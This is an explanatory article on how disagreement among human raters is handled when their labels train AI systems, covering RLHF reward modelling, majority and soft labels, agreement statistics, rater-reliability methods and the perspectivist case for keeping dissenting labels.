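# Annotator disagreement in AI training: noise or legitimate moral plurality

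## How human labels are collected and turned into training targets

Annotator disagreement occurs when people who label data for an AI system give different answers about the same item. Companies that build language models pay raters (also called annotators or labelers) to judge whether a text is offensive, whether a model should have refused a request, or which of two replies is better. These judgments become the targets that a model learns to reproduce. Training needs a target for every example, so when raters disagree, developers have to decide what to use. They usually take a majority vote, average the answers, or pool them all. Some researchers regard the disagreement as error and want to remove it. Others think much of it reflects real differences in values and want to keep the dissenting labels. Another view is that any rule for combining labels favours some people over others, so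 developers should choose the rule openly and defend it.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which raters disagreed about two chatbot responses. The user had asked what concepts the chatbot would put into a video game whose objective was to overthrow the US government. One response was a refusal, and the other called the question fascinating and answered it. Suppose five raters see the two responses, and three prefer the answer while two prefer the refusal.

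### Two kinds of label

A rater can judge one item on its own, either by putting it in a category (such as labeling a joke offensive or not offensive) or by rating it on a scale. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 response pairs, three to five raters give each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. In a preference comparison, the rater instead picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings often kept as side information. A comparison is only relative, so when both responses are wrong, the preferred one is just the less wrong of the two.

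Some information is lost before different raters' labels are combined. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters say how strongly they preferred a response. They then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and equal in weight, with no ties. A rater who found a refusal infuriating therefore left the same record as one who found it moderately worse than the other response.

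### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, the language model generated responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

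The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers the answer. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Of our five raters, 60% prefer the answer, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.41.

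Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with $r_w$ the score of the response the rater chose and $r_l$ the score of the other, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the rater's ranking.

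Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one score per response treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. When raters really do differ, the fitted scores amount to a vote. Under ideal conditions, they rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

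The last step can enlarge a small margin a great deal. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they view it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. RLHF looks for a policy with high reward but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work through, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

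Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer the video-game question or to refuse, and the reward gap is 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model answers 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred an answer. With $\beta = 5$ it answers 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$ about 98%. At that point it refuses only about 2% of the time, even though two of the five raters wanted a refusal and the reward model represented that split correctly.

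### Majority, soft and pooled labels

The reward model often never receives the split among annotators. The simplest procedure records only the majority label, which discards the minority's labels and makes a three-to-two vote look the same as a five-to-nothing vote. With a single recorded winner, the loss on that item keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, instead of reaching a minimum at 0.41, the gap that matches a three-to-two split. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems flatten labels this way. One practical reason to do so is that it can raise agreement with the researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that taking the most common label of three raters instead of one rater's label raised this agreement from 72% to 77%.

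A soft label keeps the margin between responses by using the share of raters who chose each one as the training target. If three out of five raters choose one response, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by 0.41. The label discards the raters' identities and how many there were, so 300 out of 500 gives the same target as three out of five.

When labels are pooled, each one becomes a separate training example, so this item yields three that favour the answer and two that favour the refusal, with no record of who gave which. The five losses add up to five times the soft-label loss, so they reach their minimum at the same gap, but an item with five raters now counts five times as much as an item with one. Without rater identities, it is impossible to tell whether the two people who wanted a refusal also dissented together on a hundred other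 political prompts, so a coherent minority view can produce the same data as scattered careless clicks.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the choice more broadly as one between a binary measure (yes or no) and a scalar one (the percentage of yes answers). But a scalar target does not guarantee that a reward model will recognise contested items, because the model has to generalise from many prompts at once and cannot fit each pair separately as in the arithmetic above. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, using either majority labels or all the individual labels. With majority labels, the model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 where raters agreed and 0.80 where they diverged. With all labels, the figures were 0.67 and 0.66. Using all the labels therefore made the model less confident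 overall, but not noticeably less confident on pairs that divided raters than on pairs where they agreed. The test used a fairly small model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and a few hundred examples, so it is best read as a warning about the default method.

In many datasets, only one person labels each item, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by a single contractor to save money. Zhang and colleagues write that public preference datasets before theirs either had one rater per item or had already merged several raters' labels into one. If one person drawn from our five judges the video-game pair, the dataset will record the answer as preferred with probability 60% and the refusal with probability 40%, with no sign of doubt in either case. A reward model may still pick up the overall proportion from thousands of similar prompts, but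 nobody can look up whether people disagreed about any one prompt.

### Measuring agreement

When several people label the same items, the simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give the same label. Five raters form ten pairs. If three choose an answer and two choose a refusal, three pairs agree on the answer and one on the refusal, so raw agreement is 40%.

Raw agreement flatters raters when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

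$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In a hypothetical example, two raters label 100 jokes. Both call 20 offensive and 60 harmless, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling ten of those offensive. Raw agreement is 80%. Each rater calls 30 jokes offensive in total, so random labels in those proportions would agree 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. If each rater instead called only ten jokes offensive, and never the same ones, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would drop to −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

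Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic based on disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle more than two raters, missing labels, and scales on which a 1 against a 5 is worse than a 4 against a 5. For both kappa and alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A weighted version of kappa also penalises large gaps more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both low.

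The early RLHF papers mostly reported raw agreement rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people choose among four options, so random guesses would agree 25% of the time. This makes its rates look worse than they are when compared with rates from two-way comparisons. The last column below applies the kappa formula to each rate, on the rough assumption that raters pick every option equally often.

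| Work | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other (four options) | about 60% | 0.47 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with hired raters (four options) | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
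| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied none | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | about 63% | 0.26 |

The Anthropic figure is lower partly because it measures agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, rather than agreement among raters. Bai and colleagues also let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who supplied their training data, using tests that included agreement with the researchers, yet the unscreened raters agreed with one another more often. The reward models learned from the screened raters and predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

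Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average agreement rate. Raters would agree about 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, or if they split 84 to 16 on every comparison. Coyne makes the more basic objection that agreement statistics test quality only if there is some standard for raters to converge on. If raters are there to represent a divided public, low agreement may be an accurate result.

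### AI feedback and written rubrics

These rates date from when people supplied nearly all the comparisons, but language models now supply many of them. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment from a capable model costs less than a cent.

The earliest large-scale method of this kind was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses. A model also chooses between the two responses in a pair, producing the comparisons that raters used to make. Anthropic still uses the approach. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role" in the company's training process, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models use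 its principles to critique and revise their own answers instead of relying solely on human feedback.

A rubric is a more detailed checklist for one prompt, with items such as whether a response names exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture. A judge model marks each response against the rubric, and the marks serve as the reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision when answers can't be checked automatically. Models can also write the rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts with machine-written rubrics as the reward, and that model outscored one trained with a rival method's rubrics at every checkpoint. The final evaluation, though, used rubrics written by human experts.

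Human comparisons have mostly moved to other parts of the process rather than disappeared. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model partly by rewarding it when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models.

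Replacing human labels with AI labels can reduce noise, but it can also hide disagreement among people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently name a winner even on pairs that divide human raters. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 chatbot responses, and an AI judge matched the average human score better (an alpha of 0.58) than individual workers matched the average of the others (0.32). This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for the average worker, but no evidence that it can stand in for one who dissents.

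Even with a written principle, someone still has to decide how to treat the video game prompt. A rubric could reward a response for engaging with the fiction or for declining to discuss overthrowing a government, and whoever writes that line settles the three-to-two split before any rating takes place. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about constitutions, which combine many people's principles into one text but still require someone to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

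## The case for treating disagreement as noise

Raters also disagree in fields where few people doubt that there is a right answer. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia from recordings of brain activity. On the noise view, offensive jokes and contested chatbot replies have right labels too. Each rater sometimes misses the right label, so developers collect several labels for each item to recover it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) defines noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label".

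### Why voting works when there is a right answer

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a group vote beats a single judge. Suppose three raters each label a joke correctly 80% of the time, and one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. Together that makes 89.6%. For any odd number $n$ of raters who are each right with probability $p$,

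$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Five raters together reach 94.2% accuracy, and eleven reach 98.8%. A developer can therefore get labels more accurate than any single rater's, without knowing who is right about a particular joke.

Majority voting only improves labels if raters are right more often than wrong. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of five only 31.7%, so adding raters makes the labels worse. Basile and colleagues raise this problem for complex cases, where most raters can be wrong and the real experts are a minority.

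Raters also have to err independently, and keeping them apart does not guarantee that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never talk to each other still share evidence, language and concepts, so their errors tend to coincide. If five raters don't recognize a slang term as a slur, they will all approve it, and their five labels will provide about as much information as one.

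### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Majority voting gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight raters when nobody knows the right answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors had taken patients' histories and the records conflicted. Measuring a doctor's error rate requires the true answers, and inferring the true answers requires the error rates. Dawid and Skene alternate between the two:

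1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how often each rater gives each label to items of each category. Also work out how common each category is.
3. Use those rates to recompute the probability of each possible label for every item, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

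Step 3 is an application of Bayes's rule. If $\pi_z$ is the share of items whose true category is $z$, and $\theta_j(y \mid z)$ is how often rater $j$ gives the label $y$ to such items, then

$$P(z \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \propto \pi_z \prod_j \theta_j(y_j \mid z)$$

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example, adapted here to jokes, in which accounting for raters' error rates overturns a majority vote. Suppose 20% of all jokes are offensive, and two of three raters call a particular joke offensive. The first catches 75% of offensive jokes but also flags 40% of harmless ones, and the second catches 65% but flags 30%. The third rater, who calls the joke harmless, catches 90% of offensive jokes and correctly passes 80% of harmless ones. Multiplying the share of jokes in each category by the probability of each rater's answer gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1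 = 0.00975 for "offensive" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for "harmless". The first figure is 11% of their sum, so the joke has only an 11% chance of being offensive.

When a method estimates each rater's error rates, a rater who clicks "offensive" 90% of the time whatever the joke has no effect on the result. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the method uses the estimated error rates to reverse the wrong labels. If too many raters are always wrong, though, the method cannot tell which labels are correct.

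Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdworkers who chose which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per sentence. It gave most sentences a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones. So the answer may be recoverable even when annotators agree poorly. However, the model used to estimate certainty assumes that the word has one true sense in each sentence, so its results cannot support that assumption.

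### Gold questions, screening and filtering

Developers also try to keep bad labels out of the data by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and dropping raters who miss too many of them. This assumes that the developer's answers are right and that raters who miss them are unreliable elsewhere too. That is a safe assumption when the task is counting how often a name appears in a document, but when raters judge whether a joke is offensive, the gold answer is somebody's opinion, and the test removes people who do not share it.

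OpenAI screened its InstructGPT raters before they began work, partly for agreement with its researchers. This screening assumes that the researchers have the right standard.

Some developers instead drop the items on which raters disagree. Kraus and Kroll use disagreement to measure how hard an item is and exclude items above a threshold. This assumes that a disputed item has a single right answer that is difficult to see. Their method would remove the video-game prompt from the dataset, so the trained model would have to extrapolate from easier prompts when a user asked something similar.

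Another option is to drop the raters who agree least with the others, on the assumption that bad raters are the unusual ones. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this method and two more elaborate reliability scores on datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers: 19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other. Careless labels are a real problem, but the results show that disagreeing with other raters is a poor sign of carelessness. Removing more than about 5% of raters pulled the average labels away from those of the genuine raters under every method, and the methods often removed dissenters instead of spammers. Most spammers' labels looked like anyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and a person who always clicks "no" agrees with the majority whenever "no" is the common answer.

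### Why developers want a single answer

Even a developer who doubts that there is one right answer has reasons to train a model on a single answer. The model has to do something with the video-game prompt. If it answered 60% of the time, to match the raters, whether a user got an answer or a refusal would depend on luck, and anyone refused could ask again.

Companies also need a policy they can apply consistently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) notes that social media companies moderate posts under specific and extensive rules, and that a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's rules in 2021. A platform would struggle to defend removing one post and keeping an identical one because different raters happened to see them.

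Combining labels can even help a model represent different groups of raters. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) trained models to predict how demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, models trained on combined labels, including simple majority votes, generally did better than models trained on every individual label. For offensiveness, the choice made no significant difference.

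These are good reasons to settle on one answer, but they do not show that the outvoted raters made a mistake. A parliament also has to pass one version of a law, and members who vote against it have not necessarily misunderstood anything.

### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

Whether disagreement counts as error depends on what the developer asked the raters to do. Röttger and colleagues call labelling prescriptive when raters apply a rule that the developer wrote, and descriptive when they give their own view. If two raters apply the same rule and disagree, one of them has misapplied it or the rule is inadequate, so Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive labelling as "a call to action". In descriptive labelling, two people can give opposite answers to "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and both be right, though either may have misclicked.

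To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| What the raters received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
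| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria made no difference by itself. Raters who had only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views, and the posts that divided them did not differ systematically from those that divided the first group.

A lot of preference data mixes the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged harm by their own definitions, as in descriptive annotation, but Bai and colleagues fitted a single score to their answers. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches neither capture a range of beliefs nor consistently encode one.

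The noise view is strongest where a detailed rule exists. Condorcet's calculation applies only if there is a right answer that does not depend on the vote. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard constructed by a society would suffice if it exists before the decision. A written policy seems to meet that condition. For a rater acting on the designer's behalf, the right label is whatever the policy implies.

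### When raters hold different standards

Without such a rule, the calculation can mislead. Suppose that 70% of potential raters think jokes about religion are harmless unless they encourage hostility, that 30% think mocking anything sacred is offensive, and that everyone applies their own standard perfectly. If a joke mocks a saint without encouraging hostility, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it harmless 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five raters, about 98% with 25, and more than 99.99% with 101.

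These figures come from Condorcet's formula with $p$ = 0.7, but $p$ is now the share of people who hold a standard rather than a rater's chance of being right. Adding raters makes the developer more certain which standard is more popular but gives no evidence about which is correct. If the developer had recruited from a country where the shares were reversed, the same procedure would have made the developer just as certain of the opposite label.

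Dawid and Skene's method uses a record of who gave which label, which is needed to distinguish a second standard among annotators from scattered mistakes. But the method assumes each item has one true label, so it can only represent a second standard as a higher error rate for the annotators who hold it.

In an example where all the raters label 1,000 jokes, the majority and the dissenters agree that 200 are offensive and 600 are harmless. The other 200 are about religion, and the majority calls them harmless while the dissenters call them offensive. Step 1 adopts the majority's labels, so 800 jokes count as harmless. In step 2, the majority's raters have no errors, while the dissenters appear to call 25% of harmless jokes offensive. Step 3 therefore discounts the dissenters' "offensive" labels, and the majority's labels stand. The next round changes nothing, so the method has converged.

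With those error rates, the method can even overrule the dissenters when they outnumber the majority raters. Suppose three dissenters rate a new joke about a saint as offensive and two majority raters rate it as harmless, and assume the majority raters have a 1% error rate in each direction. The weight for "harmless" is 0.8 × 0.25³ × 0.99², or about 0.012. The weight for "offensive" is 0.2 × 1³ × 0.01², or 0.00002. The method therefore gives the joke a probability above 99% of being harmless.

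Ivey and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated 150 raters, 80% of them in one group and 20% in another. They compared majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods as they raised the share of items that divided the groups. All five kept recovering the larger group's labels but missed more and more of the smaller group's. The estimates of rater quality also became less accurate. Scores from MACE, a descendant of Dawid and Skene's method, had a correlation of 0.58 with raters' true competence, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' own method, which allows each group its own true label. They warn that a developer using the older methods could mistake good raters who disagree systematically for bad ones.

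Defenders of the noise view can answer that the dissenters may have misunderstood the task. Annotators who consistently misread a task produce the same pattern in the data as annotators who consistently hold different values. Researchers can try to distinguish the two by explaining the task better and checking who still dissents.

### How much clearer guidelines help

The strongest evidence that explaining the rules reduces disagreement is Röttger and colleagues' experiment, in which detailed guidelines raised raw agreement from about 73% to 94%. Studies of AI judges also support this. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) revised ambiguous rules and found that a simulated panel of interpreters then disagreed less. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a system in which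 one AI agent invents difficult cases and another amends the rules to cover them. The amended rules made a judge model's verdicts significantly more consistent, with no change to the model.

He and colleagues also found that ordinary principles leave much room for interpretation. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five models judge whether chatbot replies complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations. Clearer wording would presumably reduce this disagreement, but He and colleagues note that vague wording helps drafters agree on a text because each of them can read their own meaning into it. If the rule had to be precise, the drafters would disagree while writing it.

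Some disagreement among people survives better guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find and fix gaps in its instructions, then had five people label each item. Raters still split on certain boundary cases. The paper attributes this to real differences between raters rather than unclear guidelines, because all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. That is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

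*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Among 950 disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% split raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". One would expect this split if raters understood a post in the same way but differed on how severe it had to be to count as hate speech, or if the instructions never made that threshold clear.

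Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of responses. Where the principles favoured one response without conflict, human raters had chosen the other 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the principles. But the principles came from a separate project, and the raters had not worked from them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well people follow guidelines they have in front of them.

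The remedy depends on the source of the disagreement. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) recommends tighter definitions and tie-breaking rules where the criteria are loose, and allows several labels where the evidence in an item supports more than one. A developer can still impose a rule in the second case. An instruction to answer any clearly fictional request would probably get all five raters to agree on the video-game prompt, which split them three to two. The two who wanted a refusal could follow the instruction correctly while thinking it wrong.

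High agreement shows that raters understood a rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

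## The case for keeping dissenting labels

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because raters were forced to make choices they might not think were valid. Under one set of guidelines, raters had to treat geographic relations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital to escape the chaos counted as placing her there.

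"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists seven mistaken beliefs about labeling data. Among them are the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is a bad sign, that detailed guidelines help, that one rater per example is enough, and that labels never go out of date. Perspectivism grew out of this work. It is the view that developers should keep individual raters' labels through training and evaluation because disagreement can be legitimate.

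### From crowd truth to perspectivism

Aroyo and Welty had crowdworkers read medical sentences, each with two highlighted terms, and choose the relation the sentence expressed between them. The workers all chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about another, which describes people using DDT on the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War. This sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it.

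Instead of taking a vote, Aroyo and Welty turned the spread of answers into a clarity score. If $n_k$ workers choose relation $k$, then

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{\max_k n_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2}}$$

A sentence scores 1 when all workers agree and 0.71 when they split evenly between two relations. A three-to-two split, like the one over the video-game prompt, scores 0.83. In their data, the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence, far more than the three to five raters that preference datasets usually have.

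They called the approach crowd truth. Later researchers found persistent disagreement in other tasks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement remained as they collected more ratings.

Basile and colleagues named perspectivism in a 2021 paper, which many works cite by its 2023 version, with Cabitza as first author. They distinguished a weak form, which collects many labels for each item but then reduces them to one, for instance by a weighted vote, from a strong form, which keeps all the labels when training or testing a model. By this definition, much of the noise view is already weakly perspectivist. Sirotkina's *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists Dawid and Skene's method as a typical weak technique. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity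 Detection* (2024) and *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) instead use "weak perspectivism" for preserving or analysing the separate labels, and "strong perspectivism" for using them in training and evaluation. Under either definition, the dispute is over the strong form.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed dropping the word "disagreement" because it suggests that two views cannot both hold. Her term "human label variation" covers only plausible differences, which may come from an ambiguous item, an unsure rater, a real clash of opinion or a question with several correct answers. It excludes errors such as slips of attention. Perspectivists who use this definition don't have to defend careless labels, but somebody still has to decide which differences are plausible. Plank called for more theoretical work on what separates an error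 from a hard case.

### Disagreement as information

The typhus sentences illustrate an epistemic argument for keeping dissenting labels, which is that developers can learn something about the item from them. Dissent can also expose a problem with the list of answers. In one of Aroyo and Welty's experiments, annotators chose "other" most often, a sign that the relations offered did not suit the sentences.

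Disagreement between raters can show that the question they were asked is unclear. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less willing to find a violation than to find the matching features, apparently because breaking a rule has consequences for someone. If a chatbot developer doesn't explain what a label is for, raters may disagree because they imagine different consequences.

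This argument justifies recording how many raters gave each answer. It doesn't depend on any view about ethics, and it holds even where there is one right answer, since a scan that radiologists disagree about is probably hard to read. But it treats dissent as a means to better labels, so a developer can discard the dissent once it has served that purpose. Aroyo and Welty gave unclear sentences less weight in training. Applying the same policy to chatbot prompts would give the video-game prompt less influence than prompts on which everyone agrees, which is a weaker form of filtering it out.

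Dissenting labels can also carry unwanted information. In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) points out that annotation is repetitive, poorly paid work, and that some variation in labels may come from those conditions. He argues that if a rater's personal reaction is what is worth recording, it matters whether the rater was tired, hungry or worried when giving it.

### The majority of raters and the majority of people affected

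One argument for keeping dissenting labels concerns representation, because raters are a small and unusual sample. Fleisig and colleagues note that in a 2016 survey, American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, were disproportionately white and young. Many projects also don't limit how many items one person can label, so a dataset can end up reflecting its most prolific workers.

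Suppose that half of a platform's users are religious, but only 20 of its 100 raters are. A joke about a saint offends 80% of the religious raters and 30% of the others, so 16 + 24 = 40 raters call it offensive and the majority label is "harmless". If the developer knows who gave which label, it can weight each group by its share of the users. The estimated share of users offended is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, and the majority label becomes "offensive". The developer could not make this correction if it had saved only the original majority label.

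Fleisig and colleagues trace some of the resistance to such corrections to people confusing two meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the rater belongs to the group a joke is about, the average may reflect prejudice instead.

The representational argument supports recruiting more widely, keeping labels separate and recording something about who gave them. It does not support giving up majority votes. Even after the correction, a majority vote overrules the 45% of users who think the joke harmless. The argument also leaves open whether everyone should count equally. A joke about a saint affects believers more than others, but fair sampling doesn't determine how much extra weight, if any, their judgments deserve.

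The case for keeping dissenting labels also relies on social categories, which can become stereotypes. Some religious believers, for example, may find a joke about their religion funny. Fleisig and colleagues review evidence that demographic traits explain only part of the disagreement among raters. In one study of hate speech, modelling gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time did not predict disagreement effectively. In another, raters' use of social media and their views on whether toxic content is a problem helped a lot with prediction. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 American adults and found that the social division that best separated raters changed from image to image.

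Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, let raters say which parts of their background mattered. Thirty crowdworkers judged the fairness of short texts, marked the words that had shaped their reading, and explained how their own experience bore on it. The answers showed that different parts of a person's identity mattered for different texts, and some workers reconsidered their views along the way. But two rounds of labelling took 32 minutes on average, and the researchers asked people to disclose painful experiences for £9 an hour. The method could suit a few hundred contested prompts but hardly most of a preference dataset.

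For larger datasets, categories seem more defensible for checking who is missing from the pool than for predicting what a particular person thinks. But weighting can't make up for missing people. If only two of the 100 raters had been religious, weighting would have made each of them stand in for a quarter of the platform's users.

### Dissent as something owed respect

Even if annotators were sampled perfectly, there would still be a moral argument for keeping dissenting labels. If informed and fair-minded people disagree about a joke, a dataset that lists it as "harmless" wrongly counts the judgment of those who were offended as a mistake. A model trained on such labels can then treat users' considered views as errors too.

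Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take this argument furthest in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They write that researchers first saw variation in labels as noise and then as a signal that could improve models. They want the field to treat it next as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) had already argued that many modern societies value accepting competing perspectives for its own sake.

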